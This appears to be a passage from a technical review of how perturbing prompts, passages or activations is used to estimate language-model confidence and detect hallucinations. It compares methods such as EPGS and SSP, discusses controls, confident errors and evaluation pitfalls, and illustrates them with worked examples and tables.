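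Averaging the changes with their signs shows the supported answer to be more sensitive than the guess even under weak noise. When the noise removes 10% of the evidence, the upward and downward jitter nearly cancel, and the average fall is 0.030 for the supported answer and 0.001 for the guess. The absolute difference that Luo and colleagues define discards the sign, so averaging it over many noise prompts wouldn't cancel the jitter.

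The illustration leaves out how the evidence is distributed. Suppose two answers start at 0.95 with $e = 4$, but one rests on eight clues worth 0.5 each and the other on a single clue worth 4. Removing one clue lowers the first answer to 0.92 and the second to 0.26. Removing all the clues lowers both to 0.26. A well-supported answer can therefore change little when some of its evidence is removed but a lot when all of it is.

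The formula also assumes that the effects of clues add up. But two copies of a passage may add little more than one, and a clue may matter only in combination with another. Deleting a passage can also leave an odd prompt, such as a question about "the passage above" with nothing above it, and that alone may lower the answer's probability. Most importantly, the formula does not account for whether the evidence is true, and false evidence raises an answer's log-odds just as true evidence does.

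### A conflict that remains

Differences in perturbation don't explain every disagreement between methods. EPGS, the gradient method of Liew and colleagues, and Sample-Specific Prompting (SSP), the trained detector of Luo and colleagues, both start from the idea of noise that preserves meaning, but EPGS treats a large reaction as a sign of error, while SSP treats it as a sign of truth.

Their perturbations can even be almost the same. Liew and colleagues tried replacing their embedding noise with irrelevant text, including the sentence "I just drank a coffee." This is close to the stylistic remark that SSP begins with. EPGS still counted a larger reaction as a sign of error, and its AUROC was 0.71 to 0.81 in six tests. (The figures need some caution, because a completely different sentence, a question about the capital of France, gave identical results to four decimal places in four of the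 six.)

An obvious way out is that the two methods measure different things. EPGS measures gradients, while SSP measures how far an internal representation shifts. To see how much this explains, take the simplest possible last step of a language model, in which the log-odds of an answer are $w \cdot h$, with output weights $w$ and internal representation $h$. The gradient of the loss $-\log p$ with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)h$. If noise changes $h$ to $\tilde{h}$, the EPGS score becomes

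$$S = (1-p)\,\|h\|\left(1 - \frac{h \cdot \tilde{h}}{\|h\|\,\|\tilde{h}\|}\right)$$

The term in large brackets is the cosine distance between the two representations, which SSP also uses, apart from its encoder and its choice of a middle layer. In this simple case, EPGS therefore contains the same measurement as SSP, multiplied by the length of $h$ and by 1 minus the answer's probability.

The extra factor can make both methods right about the same pair of answers. Suppose a true answer has a probability of 0.97 and a cosine distance of 0.30, a false one has 0.90 and 0.20, and $h$ has length 1 for both. SSP ranks the true answer higher because its distance is larger. EPGS scores are 0.009 for the true answer and 0.020 for the false one, so EPGS correctly flags the false one. But if both answers start at 0.95, the scores are 0.015 and 0.010, and EPGS flags the true answer instead. The difference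 between the quantities thus removes the conflict only if errors tend to start with lower probabilities. (The actual EPGS takes gradients over the whole last block of the network, so the relationship is looser than in this formula.)

The explanations behind the methods still contradict each other. Liew and colleagues expect noise to leave the direction of the gradient almost unchanged for facts and to change it a lot for errors. In the simple case, that means the representation shifts less for facts than for errors, whereas Luo and colleagues predict that it shifts more.

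Different kinds of error cannot fully explain the conflict either. Luo and colleagues describe hallucinations with little evidence behind them, while EPGS targets errors that a model has memorised, which might resemble the answer resting on a single clue. But Liew and colleagues also expect errors from missing knowledge to react strongly to perturbation and to get the highest scores of all.

In EPGS, the strength of the noise doesn't seem to change whether sensitivity indicates support or doubt. The default noise is probably too strong to preserve the meaning of a question, but noise 100 times weaker gave a higher AUROC in all six tests with two Llama models. The overall size of this weaker noise was about 8% of that of the embeddings in one model and 14% in the other. Paraphrasing, the change most clearly meant to preserve meaning, gave the lowest AUROC of all the perturbations in five of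 the six tests, with values between 0.65 and 0.76 across all six. However, part of the EPGS score's success may come from the gradient before any noise is added.

Luo and colleagues cite several studies for the claim that factual knowledge is more sensitive, including Meng and colleagues' work on scrambled names. Those experiments disturbed the name itself, so they provide little evidence about a remark that only changes the tone. SSP's results can't supply the missing evidence, because its training imposes the order of sensitivity and the reversed-direction experiment didn't establish which order is natural.

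A direct test would apply one untrained perturbation to the same answers and record the change in probability, the shift in the representation and the change in the gradient. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar starting probabilities would show whether the two theories make opposite predictions or whether the factor $1-p$ accounts for the difference.

### Irrelevant details in physics problems

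Testing the stability reading requires a change that is certain to leave the correct answer the same. This is hard to guarantee for a paraphrase, but it can be proved for some changes to a physics problem. Mishra and colleagues built DECOY, a set of 155 problem families, each with four versions that differ in one detail. In one family, a 2 kg object moves at 6 m/s in a laboratory with a floor area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 m². The task is to find the object's kinetic energy, which is 36 J for every floor area.

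For most families, a computer algebra program solves the physical law for the answer and checks that the symbol for the changing detail doesn't appear in the result. A solver that picked out the right law and the right quantities would do the same calculation every time, so its log-probability for the correct answer would not change. A fall in that log-probability therefore shows that an irrelevant detail affected the calculation, which means the solver used some kind of shortcut.

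On the floor problem, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer all four times, but the log-probability of that answer fell by 1.03 nats from the smallest floor to the largest.

Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if the largest drop from the base version is at least 0.5 nats. They chose this threshold using a pilot of 30 families before training any classifiers to predict sensitivity. The table gives the results for Qwen on 140 families.

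| Detail that changes | Families | Sensitive | Mean largest fall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quantity | 35 | 34.3% | 0.52 |
| An irrelevant quantity in the same units as the answer | 100 | 53.0% | 1.33 |
| The units of a relevant quantity | 5 | 100% | 9.02 |
| All | 140 | 50.0% | 1.40 |

Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive in 22.9% of the same families, and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained for reasoning was sensitive in 27.1%. The DeepSeek figure may be a poor guide to the model's reasoning, because the researchers scored the answer directly after the prompt, before the model could write out any working. Qwen and Llama had 25 sensitive families in common, compared with the 16 expected if their weaknesses were unrelated. Some problems are evidently more likely to cause sensitivity than others, but most of the sensitivity is specific to one model.

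The largest effects from irrelevant quantities occurred when the number was close to the answer. In a problem whose answer was 1.592 Hz, an irrelevant frequency of 1.6 Hz lowered the log-probability of the answer by 5.56 nats. The effect also occurred when the units differed. When the correct force was 18 N, setting the temperature of a wall to 18 °C lowered the log-probability by 2.30 nats. No physical reasoning connects the two, so the model was presumably reacting to the numeral. These were extreme cases, and over 100 families the correlation between closeness and the size of the fall was only 0.074.

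The five families with changed units fit the argument less well. In one prompt, a meter reads 200 W and the question is what the power is in watts, so the model can copy the answer. Another version gives the reading as 0.2 kW, which requires a conversion. The correct answer stays the same but no longer appears in the prompt, and a fall of 13.55 nats could reflect trouble with the conversion. Qwen was sensitive in 65 of the other 135 families, or 48%, so these five barely affect the main result.

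The choice of base version matters more. Only falls in the correct answer's probability relative to the base version count, so a family counts as stable even if every edit raises that probability by a large amount. An irrelevant detail wouldn't raise an ideal solver's probability either, so the reported percentages miss some cases in which such a detail had an effect.

DECOY gives some support to the idea that sensitivity to harmless changes indicates doubt. A classifier trained on Qwen's internal states to predict whether the model would answer correctly also predicted whether a family was sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.766. Its scores had a correlation of −0.346 with sensitivity, so the sensitive problems tended to be those it rated Qwen less likely to answer correctly. But a model can be sensitive and still be right, as on the floor problem. It can also be consistently wrong, as when Qwen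 gave the same incorrect answer, 6.0 N, at every wall temperature.

Part of this link may come from the threshold. To lose 0.5 nats, an answer with a probability of 0.95 must fall by 2.6 in log-odds, while an answer at 0.40 must fall by only 0.7. Problems on which the correct answer has a low probability therefore cross the threshold more easily, even if the irrelevant detail has the same effect on the log-odds. The wording of the answer can also lower its probability. In the torque problem, Mishra and colleagues scored "6.928 N*m", but Qwen wrote its answers with "N.m".

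An experiment on Qwen's attention heads suggests that the falls aren't just random variation. Mishra and colleagues switched off four heads in one layer and measured the falls again in 20 strongly sensitive families. On average, this removed nearly all of the original fall, and one head accounted for almost the entire effect. Random changes of equal size removed only about 2%. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the intervention hadn't damaged the model. The same approach had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek.

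A test of support would change a quantity that the correct answer depends on. If the mass in the kinetic energy problem rose from 2 kg to 3 kg, the correct answer would become 54 J, and the probability of "36 J" should fall sharply. If the model had solved the problem properly, its answer would depend strongly on the mass and not on the floor. Testing both numbers would be more informative than testing either alone, because an answer that changes with neither may be a memorised guess, while one that changes with both may depend on any number in the prompt.

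### Interpreting a score

When a detector finds that an answer barely changed under a perturbation, a user needs to know what was perturbed before counting the result for or against the answer. If it was the floor area, a sound calculation would also be stable. If it was the mass, stability means that the answer doesn't depend on the information that should determine it. If the perturbation was an added sentence or random noise, the user would first need to check that it made the evidence harder to use, for example by confirming that it clearly affects answers known to depend on the passage.

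The meaning of sensitivity also depends on what the detector measured. A representation can shift without changing the answer's probability, and a score that ignores direction treats a rise in probability the same as a fall. Whatever the detector measured, the user should compare the result with results for other answers that started from a similar probability.

Finally, the user needs to know where the model could have found the answer. If deleting a passage barely lowers the answer's probability, that is a warning when the answer could only have come from that passage, such as the date of a meeting described in private minutes. It isn't a warning when the model could have learned the answer in training or found it in a document that wasn't perturbed.

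## Limits of perturbation-based confidence estimates

A perturbation-based score can mislead even a user who knows what the detector changed and what it measured. Some problems affect these scores whether the detector treats a large reaction to the perturbation as evidence for or against the answer.

### Side effects of a perturbation

Deleting a passage removes evidence, but it also shortens the prompt and moves the question to a new position. Either change can alter an answer's probability.

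Models react to details of presentation that have nothing to do with content. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which changing capitals to lower case, or altering the spaces between parts of a prompt, led to very different responses. Reordering the worked examples in a prompt changed accuracy substantially, even in very large models.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) give an example of how format can affect a stability score in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* After Qwen3-8B correctly chose option E in a multiple-choice problem about a complex number, the researchers presented the same problem in seven other ways.

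| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| Question reworded | E |
| Equation moved before the question | A |
| Same equation in equivalent notation | E |
| Problem set out under headings | A |
| Problem told as a dialogue | none found |
| Options set out in a table | A |
| Problem translated into Chinese | none found |

The score is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that disagree, and a missing answer counts as disagreeing with every other answer. Only four pairs agree, which gives a score of 17/21, or 0.81. Leaving out the two missing answers would give 6/10, or 0.60. Part of the score therefore reflects only a program's failure to find an answer in the model's response, which may have nothing to do with doubt about the mathematics. The switches from E to A are real changes of answer, but the score doesn't distinguish doubt about the problem from trouble with tables and headings.

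Adding noise inside a model has the side effect that the model can detect it. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) showed models two sentences and disturbed the activations for one of them, either by adding random noise or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. When asked which sentence had been disturbed, all eight models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, were around 80% accurate or better at some strength of disturbance, and most reached 100%.

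In another test, the models saw one sentence and had to say whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest noise level in this test, most models answered "Yes" at least 95.9% of the time.

A True/False verdict might therefore change because the model reacts to the noise itself, even if the evidence is as usable as before. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, and its controls ruled out that noise simply makes models more likely to answer "Yes". But a detector that compares internal representations, such as SSP, could detect the same trace of the noise that the models used to locate it.

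The right noise level also differs greatly between models. Llama-3.1-8B answered simple questions reliably only up to a noise standard deviation of 0.010, while Qwen3-32B responded to noise only above 0.10. A level of 0.05 is therefore five times the limit for Llama-3.1-8B but too weak to produce a response in Qwen3-32B. Anyone who moves a detector to a new model has to choose the noise level again.

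### Matched controls

One remedy is to compare the perturbation with a control that has the same side effects but leaves the evidence intact. Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that the Java Trench is in the Indian Ocean and an equally long passage about volcanoes. The test replaces the trench passage with filler text of the same length, and the control replaces the volcano passage with the same filler. The probabilities below are invented.

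| Version | Probability of "Indian Ocean" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | |
| Trench passage replaced | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Volcano passage replaced | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Replacing any passage lowers the answer's probability by about 0.10, so the evidence accounts for roughly 0.45 of the 0.55 drop. Without the control, a user would attribute the whole drop to the evidence.

As a different kind of control, Fornasiere and colleagues kept the noise on one of two sentences but asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer in half the trials, so a model that always picked it would have scored 50%. Every model scored above 95% over a range of noise levels that it could also detect. A similar test could help set the noise strength for a confidence score by finding noise that disrupts the evidence in question but leaves the model able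 to answer easy questions about other text.

No control matches in every respect. The filler may fit better in one place than in the other, and the two passages may differ in how closely they relate to the question. Using several controls per answer would reduce this problem but require more passes through the model. None of the detectors described so far subtracts a matched control from each answer's score, so the benefit for ranking answers has not been measured.

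### False answers that depend on evidence

Even a perfect control isolates only how much an answer depends on the evidence, and the evidence may be false. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* with 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. A separate language model wrote plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer. Three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters then answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with a correct one and 15 times with a misleading one.

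The most informative questions are those that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with the misleading one. On these questions, uncertainty stayed low for all three models, even though a conflict between the passage and what the model had learned might be expected to raise it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B, uncertainty was lower than when they had answered correctly.

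Two details of the experiment make this less surprising. The prompt told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources, so they were following instructions when they repeated the false claim. In addition, the uncertainty figure averages only the most confident tokens in each response, so one low-confidence token in an otherwise high-confidence sentence would hardly affect it.

Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how far a false answer's probability fell when they removed the passage, but the fall was probably large, since the models mostly gave the correct answer without it. Under the sensitivity reading, these errors would then rank among the best-supported answers. Paraphrasing the question wouldn't help much, because the same false passage would accompany every version.

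A user can at least detect a conflict between a supplied passage and the model's parametric knowledge by asking the question again without the passage. If the answer changes, the two disagree, and someone needs to check which is right. This doesn't work for private or recent information, because the model should need the passage to answer.

### Stable scores for wrong answers

Models repeat some errors ten times out of ten, which suggests that a consistent error survives every paraphrase and a stability score misses it. An example from Bao and colleagues shows another way a stability score can miss an error. Qwen3-8B had to find $(x+2)^2$ given that $\sqrt{x+2} = 2$. It chose the wrong option, D, on the original question, but the correct option, B, in all seven altered versions.

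The seven answers agree, so the inconsistency score is zero, the best possible value. The score compares answers to the altered versions only with each other, not with the original answer, D. Comparing each of them with D would have shown no agreement and flagged the error. A stability score that leaves out the original answer measures how consistently the model answers the problem, so it cannot detect when the original answer is an exception.

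### Is it all clustering?

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty are just unsupervised clustering, which groups similar items without being given the correct groups. They argue that these methods likewise measure how well a model's outputs agree, without any information about which output is true.

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. Many methods that compare answers to reworded questions also measure only agreement. Suppose nine answers name the Indian Ocean and one names the Pacific. The score would be the same if nine named the Pacific and one named the Indian Ocean, because the calculation does not take into account which ocean is correct.

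Chen and colleagues also count self-evaluation as clustering, which is harder to accept. Their evidence is a plot of one model's internal states, in which answers with a high probability of "True" are separated from those with a low one. Many scores computed from internal states would produce a similar separation, including the supervised classifiers they exempt from their criticism. Self-evaluation also fails the swap test, because what a model has learned can lead it to give "True" a higher probability for the Indian Ocean than for the Pacific.

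The log-likelihood gap scores one fixed answer, so there are no groups to form and the description doesn't fit it either. But it shares the broader weakness, because no step in the calculation checks whether the passage or the answer is true.

Agreement often goes together with correctness, which is why these methods reach high AUROCs. Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages, and that the link fails for confident errors. They are right about confident errors, but a filter that catches scattered guesses still reduces the number of wrong answers that reach a user. Chen and colleagues also argue that a measure intended for safety has to separate right answers from wrong ones, in reply to the objection that uncertainty should describe what a model believes, even if the belief is false. Their position seems correct for a confidence score in the sense used here.

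One comparison examined which answers three methods rated most uncertain, using a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the question set QASC. The methods were semantic entropy, a graph-based measure of agreement and self-evaluation. The reported overlap figures imply that any two methods shared only 15% to 37% of their most uncertain 10% of answers, compared with 10% expected by chance. Clustering algorithms often disagree too, so this is compatible with the argument that these methods are forms of clustering, but the simpler explanation is that they measure different things.

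Chen and colleagues recommend methods and tests based on known correct answers. One test measures the share of errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. This would expose a detector that misses confident errors, but it needs a lot of data. With 1,000 correct answers, a single false alarm reaches the limit, so the few hundred test questions used for SSP on TruthfulQA would be far too few.

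Labelled training data isn't a complete solution either. SSP learned from labels but still did much worse on question sets it hadn't trained on.

### Confidence scores that shift with the wording

Xia and colleagues tested whether confidence scores change when they should and stay the same when they should. Their framework measures three properties:

- Robustness is 1 minus the typical spread (standard deviation) of the score when the instructions change but the answer keeps its meaning.
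- Stability is 1 minus the typical spread of the score across answers that mean the same thing.
- Sensitivity is how much more the score differs between a model's most common answer and its rarest one than among versions of the most common answer.

Here, sensitivity is a property of the confidence score, whereas in the sensitivity reading it is a property of the answer. None of the three measures requires knowing which answers are correct.

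The table gives averages over eleven models for six of the ten methods, on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Method | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Answer probability, rescaled | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier on internal states after the answer | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
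| Classifier on internal states before the answer | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that most methods are robust and stable but hardly distinguish answers with different meanings. The first two rows give some reason for caution about this conclusion. Rescaling passes each score through a fixed curve fitted to labelled answers. This leaves the AUROC at 0.84 but makes the method look more robust and much less sensitive, because it squeezes the scores closer together. Multiplying every score by 0.1 would do the same. Dividing each measure by the overall spread of the scores would make the comparison fairer.

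The sensitivity measure also ignores direction, so a method that rates the wrong answer higher can look as good as one that rates the right answer higher. In a simulation, scores drawn at random reached a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as self-evaluation on the SciQ question set. Only their lower stability, 0.72 compared with 0.97, distinguished the random scores.

None of the ten methods measures a drop in probability, but the spread of 0.05 to 0.07 in self-evaluation scores suggests how much such a drop might vary. If new wording shifts the scores before and after the perturbation by the same amount, the shift cancels. If it shifts them independently, the drop has a spread of about 0.07 to 0.10 ($\sqrt{2}$ times as large), which could hide a small effect of the evidence.

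Averaging over several wordings reduces this variation. Cox and colleagues apply the idea to sampled answers. Instead of asking one version of a question six times, they ask six paraphrases once each, and they report that the resulting uncertainty predicts errors better without reducing accuracy. They also split the variation among answers into two parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

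The variation in a model's answers has two parts, the average variation among answers to the same wording and the variation between the average answers to different wordings. If the second part is a large share of the total, this suggests that the model's answers depend on how a question is phrased.

With few samples, the share of variation attributed to wording is misleadingly high, because the average answers for different wordings would differ by chance even if wording had no effect. In that case, the expected share would be about $(n-1)/(m-1)$ for $n$ wordings and $m$ answers in total. This is 20% for two wordings with three answers each, and 40% for three wordings with two answers each. With only one answer per wording, the share is always 100%. A user should subtract the share expected by chance before concluding that a model is sensitive to phrasing.

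### Scores that recognise hard questions

The simulation by Xia and colleagues showed that a detector can reach a high AUROC just by recognising hard questions. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question text alone predicts whether Llama-3-8B will answer correctly. They gave each question to sBERT, a small model with 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output, without giving it Llama's answers or internal states.

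| Question set | AUROC from the question alone |
|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 |
| Explain | 0.694 |
| HaluEval | 0.684 |
| SimpleQuestion | 0.681 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 |

A classifier can use several shortcuts to predict whether a model's answer will be marked correct. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will get about half of them right, so the form of a question helps to predict the result. A model may also know more about some subjects than others. Some reference answers are also incomplete. One question set accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers "mathematics" would be marked wrong. A classifier can learn that answers to this type of question tend to be marked wrong, even when they are true.

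To remove the subject shortcut from ParaRel, Seo and colleagues put different subjects in the training and test sets. The AUROC from the question alone fell from 0.826 to 0.576, and a detector that used Llama's internal states fell from 0.888 to 0.703. On the original set, the detector was therefore only 0.06 better than a classifier that knew nothing about Llama. After the change it was 0.13 better. (Differences between AUROCs are only a rough guide, because there is less room for improvement above 0.826 than above 0.576.)

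Trained detectors such as SSP are especially vulnerable to this problem because they receive a detailed description of the question along with the labels. A plain probability drop is a single number, so it can hold much less information about the subject. Seo and colleagues note that their measure doesn't directly apply to such scores. In their tests, a score based on token probabilities, with the model told to answer in one word, rose from 0.692 to 0.731 on ParaRel when the subjects changed.

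A single number can still reflect a problem's difficulty. Bao and colleagues defined difficulty as the share of other models that got the problem wrong, and compared this with how inconsistently a model answered seven altered versions of it. The table gives the rank correlations for two sets of competition mathematics problems, where 1 means both measures rank the problems in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

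| Signal | E2H-AMC, all | E2H-AMC, correct only | HARP, all | HARP, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across versions | 0.557 | 0.550 | 0.532 | 0.423 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.476 | 0.509 | 0.398 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.481 |
| Average token entropy | 0.262 | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.150 |

Inconsistency was higher on harder problems, even among problems the model answered correctly. The same relationship appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three other kinds of task. Some of the correct answers may have been lucky, so inconsistency could still indicate how reliably the model solves a problem. But inconsistency clearly varies a lot among correct answers.

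A confidence estimate that reflects only how hard a question is can help someone decide which questions to send to an expert, but not choose between two answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 on PopQA for a classifier that uses the model's internal states from before it answers. This is slightly above self-evaluation, even though the classifier gives every answer to a question the same score.

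A better test would use several answers to each question and check whether the right ones score higher than the wrong ones, which removes every advantage that comes from the question. When a test set has only one answer per question, researchers can at least report how well the question text alone predicts errors and how much perturbation improves that prediction.

### From a drop to a probability

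To turn a drop $d$ into a probability of being right, a user can fit a curve such as this one to labelled answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bd)}}$$

With invented values of $a = -1$ and $b = 4$, a drop of 0.05 gives a 0.31 probability that the answer is correct, and a drop of 0.50 gives 0.73. The sign of $b$ shows which reading fits the data, since $b$ is positive if correct answers tend to show larger drops and negative if wrong ones do. A modest set of labelled answers can therefore determine the sign for one perturbation, one model and one kind of question, though the curve may not hold for others.

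Fitting a curve doesn't always improve calibration. When Xia and colleagues rescaled the answer probability this way, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.28 on PopQA but rose from 0.08 to 0.10 on SciQ. A curve that only rises or only falls also can't improve the ranking, except by reversing it if it was backwards.

### Access and cost

Many of these scores need more than the text of an answer. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) classifies uncertainty methods by the access they require, and the same distinction applies to the main perturbation methods.

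| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Agreement across reworded questions | the text of the answers |
| Drop in the probability of "True" | probabilities for one generated token |
| Log-likelihood gap | probabilities for every token of a fixed answer |
| SSP, noise on names, switching off attention heads | control over embeddings or activations |
| Change in the gradient | the model's weights |

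The log-likelihood gap can be hard to obtain. A service that returns probabilities only for the tokens it generates can't score the original answer after a passage is removed, because the model may now generate a different one. The True/False question avoids this problem if the service gives a probability for "True". Users of a service that returns only text have to rely on agreement between answers or on the model's stated confidence.

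The results from Zhou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much access to internal states improves confidence estimates. They compared classifiers trained on these states with the answer's probability, self-evaluation and another score based on the model's output. On TruthfulQA, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the model, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for the best of the other scores. On TriviaQA, the difference was only 0.01 to 0.04. Some of this gain must come from the labels used to train the classifiers.

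The extra computation matters most when the model has to answer again after each change. Ou and colleagues rate the computation needed for SPUQ, which varies wording and temperature, as low, but their comparison includes methods that train a whole model several times. In a separate experiment by Bao and colleagues on choosing how to reason, Qwen3-8B generated an average of 6,121 tokens per problem. At that rate, answering seven altered versions of a problem would add about 43,000 tokens.

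This extra computation may not be worthwhile for estimating difficulty. The length of the original solution, which requires no additional computation, correlated more strongly with difficulty than inconsistency did in three of the four columns above. The comparison isn't exact, because the averages cover eight models for length and only four for inconsistency.

### Frontier and long-reasoning models

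None of the experiments described so far measures how a leading 2026 model's answers change when someone perturbs the question or its evidence. Bao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 only to take over problems from weaker models. The strongest commercial model that Xia and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Meyer and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, but they reworded only the request for its confidence, not the question.

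Results from smaller models may not hold for larger ones. A model that knows more will depend less on a supplied passage, so more of its correct answers should show a small log-likelihood gap. In tests of 21 methods, Ou and colleagues also found that effectiveness depended on the type of task and whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

Long reasoning creates a problem for fixed-answer scoring. Suppose a model works out the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, writes "½ × 2 × 6² = 36" and answers "36 J". If a detector then deletes the mass from the problem but keeps the working, the answer remains highly probable because the working still contains the result, so the answer would appear not to depend on the mass.

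Deleting the working as well would measure the probability of the answer without any reasoning, which may have little to do with how the model reached it. Having the model write new working after each change avoids both problems, but it can take thousands of tokens each time, and the working varies by chance even when the problem stays the same. The detector would therefore need several solutions to each version before it could attribute a difference to the missing mass.
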